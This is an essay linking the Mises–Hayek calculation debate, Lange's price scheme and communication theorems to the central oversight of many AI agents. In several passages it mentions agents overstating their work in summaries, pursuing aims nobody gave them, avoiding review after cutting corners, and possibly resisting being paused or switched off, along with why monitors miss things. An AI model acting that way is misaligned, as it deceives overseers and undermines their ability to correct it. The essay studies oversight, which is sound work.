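# The economic calculation problem and central oversight of many AI agents

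## The calculation debate and the question it raises about supervising AI agents

The economic calculation problem is an argument against central planning. It holds that a single authority running a whole economy could not work out how best to use its labour, materials and machines, because it would lack the knowledge that market prices carry. The Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek developed the argument. Mises published it in 1920, and Hayek reformulated it in 1945. Other economists, including Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, argued that planners could make these calculations. The dispute is called the socialist calculation debate.

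An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies run such agents in large numbers, and an overseer has to catch and correct what they do wrong. The overseer may be a person, an organisation or another AI system. The argument that no planning board could know enough to run an economy raises the question of whether one overseer could know enough to supervise thousands of agents.

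### Mises and the missing unit

Socialist parties had just come to power in Russia, Hungary, Germany and Austria when von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, asked how a state that owned every factory and mine would decide what to do with them. He accepted that citizens could receive coupons for consumer goods and trade what they got. A cigar might exchange for five cigarettes, for example, and the authorities could learn from such trades what people wanted more of. But capital goods (the machines, ores and half-finished products used to make other things) would have no prices, because the state would own them all and never sell them.

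His main example is a railway. The state is considering a new line and has several possible routes. The line will make some transport cheaper, but building it will use up labour, iron, coal and machines. A private company values all of this in money and subtracts the costs from the savings. The planners can count hours of work and tonnes of iron, but they have no common unit for comparing them. The difficulty is in choosing the means, not the ends. Anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and the authorities can decide whether they would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil.

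Von Mises uses a simple example to argue against replacing money with hours of labour in economic calculation. Suppose one unit of a raw material takes an hour to produce. Product P needs two units and eight further hours of work, while product Q needs one unit and nine further hours. Both take ten hours of labour in total, but P uses twice as much of the material. If the material is scarce, that difference matters, and a count of labour hours omits it.

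He allowed some exceptions. A household can do without money accounts because the father can watch the whole of its production. So could an economy in which nothing ever changed. He also recognized that money has limits. Someone planning a waterworks cannot enter the beauty of a spoiled waterfall in the accounts and has to weigh it directly. He even conceded that planners might value a machine by asking which needs would go unmet without it. That comes close to what economists now call a shadow price, the gain from having one more unit of a scarce resource when the resource is used as well as possible. This concession is significant because if planners could state their goal as a single quantity, shadow prices would be in units of that quantity and would give planners the common unit they lacked, though they would still need the data.

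### Hayek and the scattered facts

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), the second classic text, is about the data a planner would need. Hayek argued that if someone already had all the facts about resources, techniques and wants, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But nobody has all these facts, because they are scattered among many people in pieces that partly contradict each other. A panel of experts might command scientific knowledge well enough. Hayek was more concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle this week, a cargo ship about to leave half empty, or a surplus stock that could cover a break in supplies. This local knowledge is often soon out of date. Hayek thought it mattered so much because economic problems arise only when something changes.

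Much local knowledge is lost on its way to a central office. The office works with statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore concluded that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot". He acknowledged that this is only half an answer, because the man on the spot knows little beyond his own surroundings, and his choices have to fit those of strangers.

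Prices coordinate people's separate decisions, as Hayek illustrated with tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of it disappears. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. The people who use tin don't need to know which of these happened, or where. They use less and turn to substitutes, which become scarcer too, as do the substitutes for those substitutes. Tens of thousands of people save tin without being ordered to, and perhaps only a handful know the cause. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

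Hayek offered the tin story as an illustration, without measurements. He granted that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that they work less well when prices are rigid. He came close to von Mises in arguing that even a single mind with every fact about a small economy would need numerical rates of exchange between resources. Without them, it would have to solve the whole problem again after each small change.

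### Five obstacles

The two essays mix together several reasons why a centre fails. Five are worth separating, because fixing one may not help with the others.

- Collection: the centre cannot gather all the relevant facts, or gets them too late. A head office that orders umbrellas for two hundred shops learns of Tuesday's rain from Friday's sales report.
- Computation: even with every fact in hand, the centre cannot work out the best answer in time. A school secretary has every teacher's free hours in one spreadsheet and still cannot find a timetable without clashes.
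- Tacit knowledge: people use knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words, and some knowledge arises only when somebody acts. A baker can feel when the dough is ready but cannot write it down, and nobody knows whether customers will pay more for a new loaf until the shop tries it.
- Truthful reporting: those who hold the facts may gain by misstating them. A department that expects the finance office to cut its request by a fifth asks for more than it needs.
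- A common measure: the centre has no scale on which to compare unlike things. A town council can afford either a swimming pool or a bus route, and swimmers and passengers do not add up.

Hayek is mainly concerned with collecting information, and von Mises with finding a common measure. Both discuss computation; von Mises thought one mind too weak to master the innumerable possibilities of production. Hayek wrote in his 1945 essay that some facts, such as that a machine is standing idle, cannot enter into statistics. Later writers often read tacit knowledge into this, but it is a weaker claim than that nobody could put such facts into words, and an idle machine is easy to describe. Of the five problems, truthful reporting gets the least attention in the original texts. Von Mises worried that managers who own nothing bear only moral responsibility for losses, but his concern was more about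 care and initiative than lying, and Hayek's argument would hold even if everybody were honest.

Lange replied that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, which mainly addressed the problems of computation and of finding a common measure of value. Faster computers help with computation and, if they have sensors, with some of the work of collecting information.

### What an overseer of agents has to know

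AI researchers study the supervisor's difficulty under the name "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems do what people intend, traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and gives two causes for the problem: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and complex behaviour, such as writing intricate code or summarising whole books, is hard to evaluate at all. The calculation debate divides the problem more finely.

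The overseer must first collect information about what the agents do. An agent's run leaves a trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and outputs. The overseer has to obtain the trajectories of all the agents, and of any helper agents they start, in time to act on them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) names superhuman speed and scale, and the interaction of agents with subagents, as the practical difficulties. Some facts also never enter a trajectory. For example, a record showing that an agent deleted a file may not show that it was the only copy.

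Somebody then has to read the record and judge it, which is the computation problem in a new form. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers settle for good-enough supervision of their coding agents. They skim, treating the agent's plan as a stand-in for what it did and passing tests as a stand-in for correct code. The study describes these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness. These developers know their own projects, whereas a central overseer of thousands of agents would know far less about each task and have more to review. The usual way to reduce this work is a monitor, a program or AI model that reads trajectories and flags problems. A monitor doesn't get tired, but it can only judge the information it receives.

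Both users and agents have tacit knowledge. Users often recognise a bad result that they could not have ruled out beforehand. The text a model writes may not include everything that led it to act, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that how and why neural networks work is still largely mysterious. Some harms also emerge only once agents act, for example when two agents that behaved well separately begin to interfere with each other.

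With AI agents, the problem of truthful reporting is whether an agent describes its own work accurately. If training has rewarded an agent for appearing to succeed, it may claim in its summary to have done more than it did. An overseer can check the summary against the trajectory, but this takes more reading.

The common measure becomes a scale of severity on which an overseer can rank alerts from unlike tasks. For example, an overseer with time to look at only one case may have to choose between an agent that has overwritten a colleague's test results and another that has sent a customer's address to the wrong supplier. Nobody trades alerts, so no market will supply the scale. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a similar problem in ethical oversight inside software companies. A developer knows that a temporary store keeps users' data for 72 hours after deletion and thinks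 of it as an engineering trade-off, while a manager who would see a privacy problem never hears of it. Neither is hiding anything, but no mechanism like the price system brings together what they know. Better incentives to speak up would not help much in such a case, which is a good reason to treat truthful reporting separately from the other obstacles.

### Where the analogy is weak

An overseer's job is easier than a planning board's in one large respect. The board has to find a good use for every resource, while the overseer only has to notice bad actions and can leave the rest to the agents, much as a building inspector checks the wiring without choosing the furniture. This advantage shrinks when there are more alerts than people can review, because the overseer then has to decide which alerts get attention, which is a smaller allocation problem.

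AI agents are also easier to watch than the shippers and estate agents in Hayek's essay, because developers can build them to keep detailed records automatically (Kolt 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). An overseer can also pause an agent, which nobody can do to an economy. Since Hayek's difficulty comes from change, pausing an agent while the overseer catches up on the facts ought to weaken it, though how far is uncertain. Kolt notes that stopping an agent in the middle of high-stakes work may cause losses and that some agents may be able to resist. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches and rollbacks may fail, particularly where an action is irreversible.

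Thousands of agents may be copies of one model, so much of what an overseer learns about one holds for the others, an advantage no central planner had with human workers. Hadfield and Koh observe that the limits on the growth of human firms, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, seem intrinsic to people and not to AI, and some economists now argue that AI could bring local knowledge to the centre. But copies working in different hospitals still face different patients and rules. Copies also make the same mistakes at the same time. Hadfield and Koh point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. A monitor that closely resembles the agent may also miss what the agent missed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence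 for this reason.

Most of the differences so far favour the overseer, but one works against it, which is that agents may pursue aims nobody gave them. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a problem of incomplete contracts. A designer cannot write down everything an agent should want, and so cannot be sure what the agent is optimising. The people in Hayek's economy also had their own aims, but he thought the economy existed to serve them. An overseer cannot take that view of an agent's aims. This weakens Hayek's remedy more than his diagnosis. His remedy was to leave decisions to the man on the spot, which makes sense if that man can be trusted, but in oversight the man on the spot is the agent whose aims are in doubt.

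### One overseer for many regulators

Lawyers debated a version of this question before there were AI agents to supervise. In the United States, a small office called the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews major rules from many regulatory agencies and checks that the benefits exceed the costs. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, used Hayek's ideas to defend it. She argued that each agency gets tunnel vision because it has a single mission, and so it over-regulates markets that use dispersed knowledge better than officials can.

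In *Local and Global Knowledge in the Administrative State*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2015) calls such an office a "synoptic overseer", meaning one that surveys the whole, and thinks this defence of it contradicts itself. If dispersed knowledge is a reason to distrust officials who second-guess markets, it is equally a reason to distrust an office that second-guesses the agencies. Agency staff similarly say that the reviewers spend too little time on any one rule to understand it. Vermeule thinks hiring more experts at the centre would not fully solve this, because agencies learn part of what they know by doing the work.

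A follower of Hayek could answer that the office mostly blocks rules and rarely demands them, and that blocking takes less knowledge than planning. But the office still has to tell unnecessary rules from necessary ones, and Vermeule replies that the agencies know more about that. His reply also applies to AI agents, and it reduces the building inspector's advantage, because an overseer who only stops bad actions must still know which ones are bad.

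Vermeule still wants the central office, because agencies with deep local knowledge overlook their effects on one another. They could in principle coordinate among themselves, but this is hard because there are many of them, they differ in size and procedure, and their leaders leave after a few years. His example is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where more than a dozen federal agencies took part in a slow and confused response. He adds that Hayek unfairly compared a market full of information with a lone planner, when real central bodies have staff and advisers with local knowledge of their own.

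This is also the best argument for a central overseer of AI agents, since some harms are visible only to someone who can see several agents at once. The argument may be weaker for AI agents than for federal agencies, because Vermeule relies on the difficulty of communication between agencies, and AI agents can exchange messages very easily.

### The question in writing about AI

The literature connecting the calculation debate to AI is still small, and most of it addresses questions related to supervising agents rather than supervision itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws on von Mises and Hayek to argue against an AI that would act as an ideal central planner and maximise everyone's preferences at once, partly because decentralised decisions can sometimes require exponentially less computation than a central plan. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses Hayek against legislators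 who want to regulate AI, and stresses that the knowledge they lack differs in kind and not only in amount. Hadfield and Koh, writing for a handbook on the economics of AI, cite von Mises and Hayek on how prices gather information. They warn that prices may do this badly once agents that misread their users' wishes do much of the buying. On supervision, they mostly pose questions for other economists, including whether some agents are too dangerous to admit to markets, given how little people can monitor.

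Kolt comes closest to addressing the overseer's problem, drawing on the law and economics of delegation. He argues that complete monitoring is rarely possible even among people, because it costs too much or requires the same skills the other party was hired for. AI agents are harder still to monitor because of their speed and scale, and because they may be given tasks, such as running an online shop, in which good decisions are hard to tell from bad ones. Close human supervision would also defeat the purpose of using them. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but risky, because they are open to the same failures as the agents they monitor. If they also lead people to trust agents more, a failure will do more damage.

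He also argues that monitoring finds problems but does not penalise or prevent them, a point separate from the five obstacles, which concern only what an overseer can know. An employer who catches an employee cheating can dismiss or sue them, and the threat of this keeps other employees honest. Fines and prison would not deter an agent that does not value money or freedom. Developers could perhaps build agents that do, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

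## A planning board that sets prices: Lange's proposal

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to von Mises that a socialist state could set prices for its machines and materials itself and correct them when they turned out wrong. Lange (1936) set out the scheme in the first part of *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, an article he completed in 1937. The scheme matters for supervising AI agents because its planning board allocates resources while knowing very little about what anyone does with them.

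### How the board finds its prices

Lange started by distinguishing two meanings of "price". It usually means the rate at which people exchange goods on a market, but it can also mean the terms on which someone can have one thing instead of another. Lange held that planners need prices only in this wider sense. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) describes the rules he built on this idea.

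The board first publishes a price for every machine, material and half-finished product. Consumers spend their incomes as they like and workers choose their jobs. The managers of state factories use the cheapest combination of inputs at the published prices and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. They must treat the prices as given, as a small firm in a large market would.

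The board then raises the price of copper if managers want more than the mines supply, and lowers it if copper piles up. Managers recalculate with the new prices, and the board adjusts them again. Lange wrote that the first list of prices could in theory be random, but a real board would start from the prices it inherited and make small changes.

The board sees only shortages and surpluses. It never learns how a factory makes its product, or which substitute a manager chose when copper became expensive. Much of what Hayek called local knowledge therefore stays with the people who have it, and the board has less information to collect.

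### Why a price is enough

The mathematics behind the scheme is short. Suppose a centre has H hours of something to divide among several units, and unit i gets a benefit Bᵢ(hᵢ) from hᵢ hours. The centre wants to make the sum of the benefits as large as possible without handing out more than H hours. The standard method attaches a multiplier, λ, to the limit and maximises this expression instead:

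Σ Bᵢ(hᵢ) + λ(H − Σ hᵢ)

Rearranging the terms gives:

Σ [Bᵢ(hᵢ) − λhᵢ] + λH

Each square bracket now contains only one unit's hours, so a unit that knows λ can maximise its own bracket without information about the others. Here λ works as a price per hour, and the unit requests hours until the last one adds a benefit of exactly λ.

If the requests at some price λ add up to exactly H, no other division of the hours gives a higher total benefit. Each unit has already maximized its benefit minus its cost, so another division cannot increase that difference for any unit. The hours cost λH in total under every division, so the total benefit cannot increase either. The multiplier λ is also the shadow price of the resource.

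The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that all benefits are measured in the same unit. If one team counts software faults and another counts customer complaints, the sum and λ are both meaningless, so the method presupposes the common measure that von Mises said was missing. The second is that extra hours bring diminishing returns. Suppose two teams each need a 40-hour audit, worth 40 when complete and nothing before that, and the centre has 57 hours. Each team asks for 40 hours at any price below 1 and none at any price above 1, and no price makes their requests add up to 57.

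### Sharing 57 hours of review

Three teams of AI agents share 57 hours of human review a week. The benefit of h hours is 30 ln(1+h) for team A, 20 ln(1+h) for team B and 10 ln(1+h) for team C, where ln is the natural logarithm. With these formulas, each extra hour helps a team less than the one before. The overseer who hands out the hours doesn't know the formulas.

An extra hour is worth 30/(1+h) to team A. The team sets this equal to the price p and requests 30/p − 1 hours. The other two teams calculate their requests in the same way.

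| Price per hour | Team A | Team B | Team C | Total requested | Overseer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 27 | Lower the price |
| 0.5 | 59 | 39 | 19 | 117 | Raise the price |
| 1 | 29 | 19 | 9 | 57 | Keep the price |

At a price of 1, the requests add up to exactly the 57 hours available, so by the argument above this is the best possible division. The total benefit is about 185, and a 58th hour would add about 0.99, close to the price. The overseer has announced three numbers and received nine in reply. Economists have since proved theorems about how little communication such prices need.

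Prices improve the result only slightly here. An overseer who gave each team 19 hours without consulting anyone would get a total benefit of about 180, or 97% of the best possible. An equal split wastes more when the teams differ more in their need for review, but when their needs are fairly similar, a simple rule like this may be better than going to the trouble of setting prices.

### Kantorovich and an economy without workers

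In 1939, the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich found multipliers of this kind for production as a whole while developing linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when inputs and outputs rise in proportion to each other. He named the multipliers "objectively determined valuations" and later won a Nobel Prize for this work. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) uses Kantorovich's result to ask whether an economy with no human workers or managers would be centrally planned or made up of competing agents.

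In McAllester's model, an economy consists of processes that run at different rates, each using up some goods and producing others. The aim is to maximise the value of the goods that reach consumers, measured at the prices they pay. Some goods, such as engines that only ever go into cars, never reach consumers and so have no market price. This is the problem von Mises raised about capital goods, and the model uses shadow prices in place of the missing market prices. A plan satisfies the condition for an optimum exactly when there are shadow prices for these goods at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If a car sells for $20,000 and everything in it except the engine costs $17,000, the engine's shadow price is $3,000, and the process that makes engines has to break even at that price.

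McAllester concludes that central optimisation and profit-seeking by separate agents are essentially equivalent. Since both have the same optimum in theory, the choice between a planner and competing agents depends on how each finds the prices. A planner who computes them needs to know the inputs and outputs of every process, while an agent that can see the prices needs to know only those of the process it runs.

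The theorem doesn't show how to reach the optimum. It covers a fixed set of techniques, and its condition concerns only small changes, so a plan can satisfy the condition without being the best one. McAllester expects a real automated economy to improve its plan in small steps, remeasuring consumer prices as it goes. He leaves open whether such a process would keep matching what people want to buy, and whether the mathematics explains why groups of AI agents with different aims are useful in general.

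### Hayek's reply

Hayek answered Lange and the British economist H. D. Dickinson, who had proposed a similar scheme, in a 1940 article he later included in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He accepted that trial and error could find the right prices if the facts stayed the same for long enough. But the facts change daily, so prices have to follow quickly. The board can act only after managers have reported, officials have checked the reports and resolved the contradictions, and everyone has received the new price list. Hayek complained that neither Lange nor Dickinson said how long a price would last. He compared the result to an army in which soldiers can move only by special command and only the exact distance headquarters orders.

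This objection is weaker for AI agents, which can respond to a new price within seconds. It remains as strong when a person has to work out the request, or when the reviewers need days to switch from one kind of work to another.

Hayek's second objection was that many goods are not standard. A board can set a price for a whole class of goods, but then nobody can pay extra to relieve a sudden local shortage. Ships, buildings and much machinery are made to order, and the same product is rarely made twice. To price them, the board would have to examine the calculations of every possible supplier and buyer, which Hayek thought would cause endless delay or become a pure formality. Human review is not standard either. An hour from a security engineer can't replace an hour from a lawyer, and neither helps a team much if the reviewer has never seen its code. An overseer could set separate prices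 for separate skills, but the more prices it set, the fewer requests it would have to learn from for each one.

The third objection concerned the managers. Hayek granted that they would be as capable and as keen to cut costs as any capitalist, but he argued that people have to discover the cheapest method, often again from day to day. In a market, anyone who finds a cheaper method can undercut the existing firms, but under Lange's scheme a newcomer must first convince the board. The board must also check whether managers obeyed the rule to produce at the lowest cost, which requires working out what they could have done as well as what they did. Managers who expect such an inspection will prefer decisions they can defend to decisions that turn out well, and will avoid risks because someone else will judge afterwards whether a failed venture was reasonable.

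This objection applies to oversight better than the other two do. With prices, the overseer doesn't need to know what the teams know, but it does need that knowledge to check that they respond honestly to the prices. In the example, the overseer would have to estimate the benefit of reviewing team A's work to verify the team's request for 29 hours.

Lange promised Hayek a reply in the autumn of 1940 but didn't write one, according to Kowalik's *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (1987). When a publisher asked him in 1945 for a new edition of his book on the scheme, he declined because his views had moved too far from it. Kowalik thinks the most likely reason is that Lange had come to favour a mixed economy with a full market mechanism.

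### Planning by quantities in the Soviet Union

Soviet planners worked mainly with quantities. The encyclopedia entry *Material Balances* describes how Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, had to match the sources of thousands of goods with their uses every year. Planners ranked goods by priority, sent provisional targets to enterprises, and worked towards a balance. According to *The Role of Prices in a Socialist Economy*, prices had only a minor role in such systems, as a form of cost accounting.

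Balancing was hard because every change set off others. More oil requires pipes, which require steel, which requires ore, coal and perhaps new machines, which require more steel. P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union* reports that in 1973 Gosplan worked out balances for 1,943 of the most important items, covering 70% of industrial production. *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), from the history blog Merchants and Mechanics, reports that there were 12 million identifiable goods and that an annual plan included balances for fewer than 30,000. The two counts probably cover different levels of the system, but by either count the planners handled most goods as part of a broad category or not at all.

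The consequences were much as Hayek would have predicted. Cottrell and Cockshott cite the economist Alec Nove's account that orders to factories were too general, specific supplies did not match what was needed, and managers bartered informally to fill the gaps. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* adds that the centre received unreliable data, and that factories hoarded materials and made their own components because they could not count on deliveries.

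This shows how people behave when a centre hands out scarce things on request and they cannot rely on getting them later. A team that doubts whether reviewers will be free next week has the same reason to book them now. But it doesn't test Lange's scheme directly, because the Soviet planners didn't use prices to find out what was scarce. In another paper from 1993, *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union*, Cottrell and Cockshott argue that the Soviet collapse was the failure of one form of planning and that others are still possible.

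### Whether computers settled the matter

Lange answered Hayek in a 1965 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, written the year Lange died. He said that if he were writing his old article again, his answer would be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, and a poor one, because it is slow, swings back and forth, and may never settle. He added that its price changes make some groups richer and others poorer along the way.

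Lange conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that a computed forecast of what consumers want would still need confirmation from an actual market. But he thought markets could not guide long-term planning, because a large investment changes the conditions that today's prices reflect. Long-term plans therefore need estimates of future shadow prices, which only computation can provide.

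The computer version in Lange's essay solves the problem of computation but not the problem of collecting the data, and it gives up the best feature of the 1936 scheme. In that scheme, managers could respond to posted prices without sending the board everything they knew. A computer that solves the equations in a second needs all of that knowledge beforehand. Dickinson had already seen this problem. Hayek reported that Dickinson gave up the idea of solving the equations directly because the data would keep changing, although he still thought the calculation was possible.

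Cottrell and Cockshott, an economist and a computer scientist who favour planning, agree with part of this criticism. They doubt that planners could know in advance how consumers would respond to every set of prices. They also reject the original trial-and-error method, because while the prices are still wrong, factories will request inputs that don't exist and the shortages will spread.

Cottrell and Cockshott instead propose that a computer calculate a plan in which every product's inputs are available, while shops adjust the prices of consumer goods until the goods sell out. Each good also carries a label showing the labour time that went into it, directly and through its inputs. If a good sells for more labour time than its label shows, the next plan calls for more of it. Von Mises had rejected labour time as a unit, but Cottrell and Cockshott defend it as an adequate though imperfect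 measure of cost.

They also worked out how long the calculation would take. Nove had estimated that the Soviet economy had about 10 million products. Solving for all of them by the textbook method would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years. An approximate method that improves its answer over 20 rounds would reduce this to about three years. But most products need few others as direct inputs. If the average is 100 and the program skips the empty entries in the input-output table, the time falls to 17 minutes. For comparison, the Soviet planners' first table of this kind, in 1960, distinguished 157 products.

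The 17-minute figure convincingly answers the objection that there are too many equations to solve, but it doesn't cover gathering the data, as Cottrell and Cockshott acknowledge. To gather the data, they propose a network of personal computers in enterprises, with a standard code for every product. This network might carry facts that managers already have and are willing to report. To discover facts that nobody has yet, such as whether a new process works, they would set aside part of society's labour for experiments. At least two agencies would award funds, so that one refusal wouldn't end a project. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that only capitalists can experiment, though the agencies would still have to judge proposals as outsiders, which was Hayek's complaint about the planning board.

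### A planner and two markets in simulation

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) is a recent attempt to compare planning with markets by experiment. It analyses a program that generates artificial economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, and runs three systems in each. In the first, a planner receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand, calculates each sector's required output, and gives priority to essential goods. In the second, an ordinary market, firms respond to prices that rise and fall with excess demand over ten rounds. The third is an improved "meta-market" with smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate part of the program scores each outcome on eleven kinds of loss, from unmet essential needs to administrative cost, under 25 weightings.

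The planner outperformed both markets in every economy tested. Its average loss in the ten main economies was 0.10, against 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market, and the results for five further economies were nearly the same. A search for conditions in which the planner would do worse than a market found none, though an economy with scarce capacity came close. Fernández Salguero then ran another hundred economies, and the planner did best in all of them.

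He nevertheless concludes that the result doesn't show that planning is superior, because the program favours the planner in several ways. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm and none can enter, while the planner sets a target for every sector. The planner's rights violations are zero by assumption. Only the planner has a rule to meet essential needs, and the scoring directly counts whether those needs are met.

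The simulation's most important bias for the calculation debate is that it gives the planner the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no centre could assemble. Fernández Salguero warns that a fair test must not give the planner the true state of the economy while the market has to discover it, or the reverse. Yet this planner misjudges demand by only about 3%, and it receives the full table of which sectors supply which, every sector's capacity, and a correction based on an average of hidden local information. The program also leaves out the "polycentric" planning of the title, in which regional bodies make their own decisions.

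The program solved the production equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. This result doesn't depend on the others, and it supports Cottrell and Cockshott's position on computation.

The study also tested false reports by having 1,500 participants all exaggerate their needs by between 15% and 140%. An audit caught 91% of them, and they ended up worse off than if they had told the truth. But the audit started with a good estimate of each participant's real need, and nobody could tamper with it. An overseer with such good estimates would have little need for the participants' reports.

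### What the review hours leave out

The teams in the example told the truth. Suppose instead that team C asks for hours as if its benefit were 30 ln(1+h), three times its real benefit. The price that balances the requests rises to 1.33, and team C gets 21.5 hours instead of 9, with most of the extra hours coming from team A. This one team's exaggeration lowers the real total benefit to about 179, slightly less than an equal split would give.

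Making the teams pay for hours discourages exaggeration if they pay from a budget they could put to other good uses. Team C would then lose more by exaggerating than it gained. An accounting price that nobody really pays gives no such protection, and Kolt's doubt about fining an agent that doesn't value money applies to this budget as well. Real payment also gives a team large enough to move the price a reason to understate its demand. Team A could bring the price down to 0.82 and come out ahead by asking for about 22 hours instead of 29. Lange's rule that managers must treat prices as given forbids this, but the overseer cannot see when a team breaks it.

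The example also assumes that each team wants the review. A factory manager wants copper, but a team whose agents have been cutting corners may prefer not to be reviewed, and it will request too little review at any price. The formula has to use the benefit to the overseer, so the team is reporting a benefit that it may not receive itself.

Even an honest team may not know what a review is worth, because that depends largely on what the reviewer finds. Suppose team C's agents have introduced an unnoticed security flaw, so the real benefit of reviewing their work is 30 ln(1+h), but the team sincerely believes it is 10 ln(1+h). It asks for 9 hours when it should have 21.5. The requests still add up to 57, so the overseer sees neither a shortage nor a surplus and leaves the price at 1. The team may not notice its mistake for months, whereas a factory that orders too little copper soon runs short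 and orders more.

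## How much agents must report: theorems on communication

In the example of the 57 review hours, the overseer found the best division by announcing three prices and reading nine replies. Hayek thought prices required unusually little communication, but he compared them only with a planner who collects all the facts, as Segal (2006) notes in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*. To find out whether some other scheme might need even fewer messages, economists had to count messages in a way that applied to every possible scheme.

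### Hurwicz and the message space

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had studied with Hayek in London, worked out how to do this. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, in 1960 he defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages to each other or to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance assigns the outcome. Markets and planning boards both fit this definition. A mechanism's message space is the set of messages it might use, and its size is how many separate numbers a message has to contain.

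Albrecht (2023) explains the count in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* with an example of six people. Three buyers value an item at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers have costs of $0, $1 and $2. Someone who knows all this announces a price of $1.50 and says that the two buyers who value the item most should trade with the two sellers who have the lowest costs. Each person checks only their own part. For example, the buyer who values the item at $2 gains by paying $1.50, and the one who values it at $1 would lose. If all six accept, an outsider who knows nobody's valuation can be sure the outcome is efficient, meaning no change would help one person without hurting another.

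The announcement contains six numbers, which are the price and five of the six trades. The last trade follows from the others because purchases must equal sales. But the valuations and costs are also only six numbers, so using prices doesn't reduce communication here. It does when people's wants are more complicated. In the review-hours example, each team has a different benefit for every number of hours, so listing the benefits of 1 to 57 hours for all three teams would take 171 numbers. Since team C gets the hours left over, three numbers are enough to confirm the best division: a price of 1, 29 hours for team A and 19 for team B.

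### The smallest possible message

The same count works for any number of traders, N, and goods, L. One good can serve as money, so L−1 prices are enough. Each trader's purchases of the other goods determine how much money that trader has left, so a trade also takes L−1 numbers. The last trader's purchases follow from everyone else's. The whole message therefore contains this many numbers:

(L−1) + (N−1)(L−1) = N(L−1)

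Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that any mechanism that always reaches efficient outcomes must communicate at least as many numbers as the competitive market does. Jordan's *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely* (1982) showed that only the competitive market achieves this minimum while leaving every consumer at least as well off as before trading. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the minimum to economies with production.

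These theorems assume that wants are convex, which roughly means that people like a mixture at least as much as the extremes, and that production has no economies of scale. The two 40-hour audits in the previous section break this assumption, because half an audit is worth nothing. The theorems also assume that everyone follows the rules honestly.

A more technical assumption rules out encodings that make the message space look smaller without reducing how much traders report. Without it, a trader could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, and the message space would look half as large. Mount and Reiter excluded such encodings by requiring a kind of continuity, since a tiny error in a packed number can greatly change the numbers it encodes. For example, 0.5000 unpacks to 0.50 and 0.00, but 0.4999 unpacks to 0.49 and 0.99. Walker's *On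 the informational size of message spaces* showed that their theorem is true under some definitions of informational efficiency and false under others, though it holds under the one Walker considers best.

Albrecht concludes that better computers cannot change the comparison, because a planner could at best copy the market. This is correct about the number of messages, but it is not an argument against a board that sets prices. Chander (1983) showed in *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation* that a planning process based on the economist Fred Taylor's ideas for a socialist economy is also informationally efficient, meaning that no decentralised process with similar properties can have a smaller message space.

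The minimum also matters only when communication capacity is limited. For 10,000 traders and 100 goods, the minimum is 990,000 numbers, or about 8 megabytes. A central computer could easily receive a thousand times as much. The theorem therefore shows that prices require little communication, but not that a centre would be overwhelmed without them.

However, L can be much larger than it looks, because in the standard theory of complete markets, steel delivered next March if a certain mine floods is a different good from steel delivered then if it doesn't. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note that its author calls "seriously underbaked", suggests that such markets might only swap one planner with an impossible task for a huge number of traders with unbearable transaction costs.

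### When things are worth more together

Communication is a much bigger problem when goods are indivisible and worth more in combination. Nisan and Segal (2006) studied this case in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. They were motivated by auctions of items such as broadcasting licences, where a bidder may want two neighbouring regions or neither. With L items, a bidder may value each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles differently, which means more than a billion valuations for 30 items.

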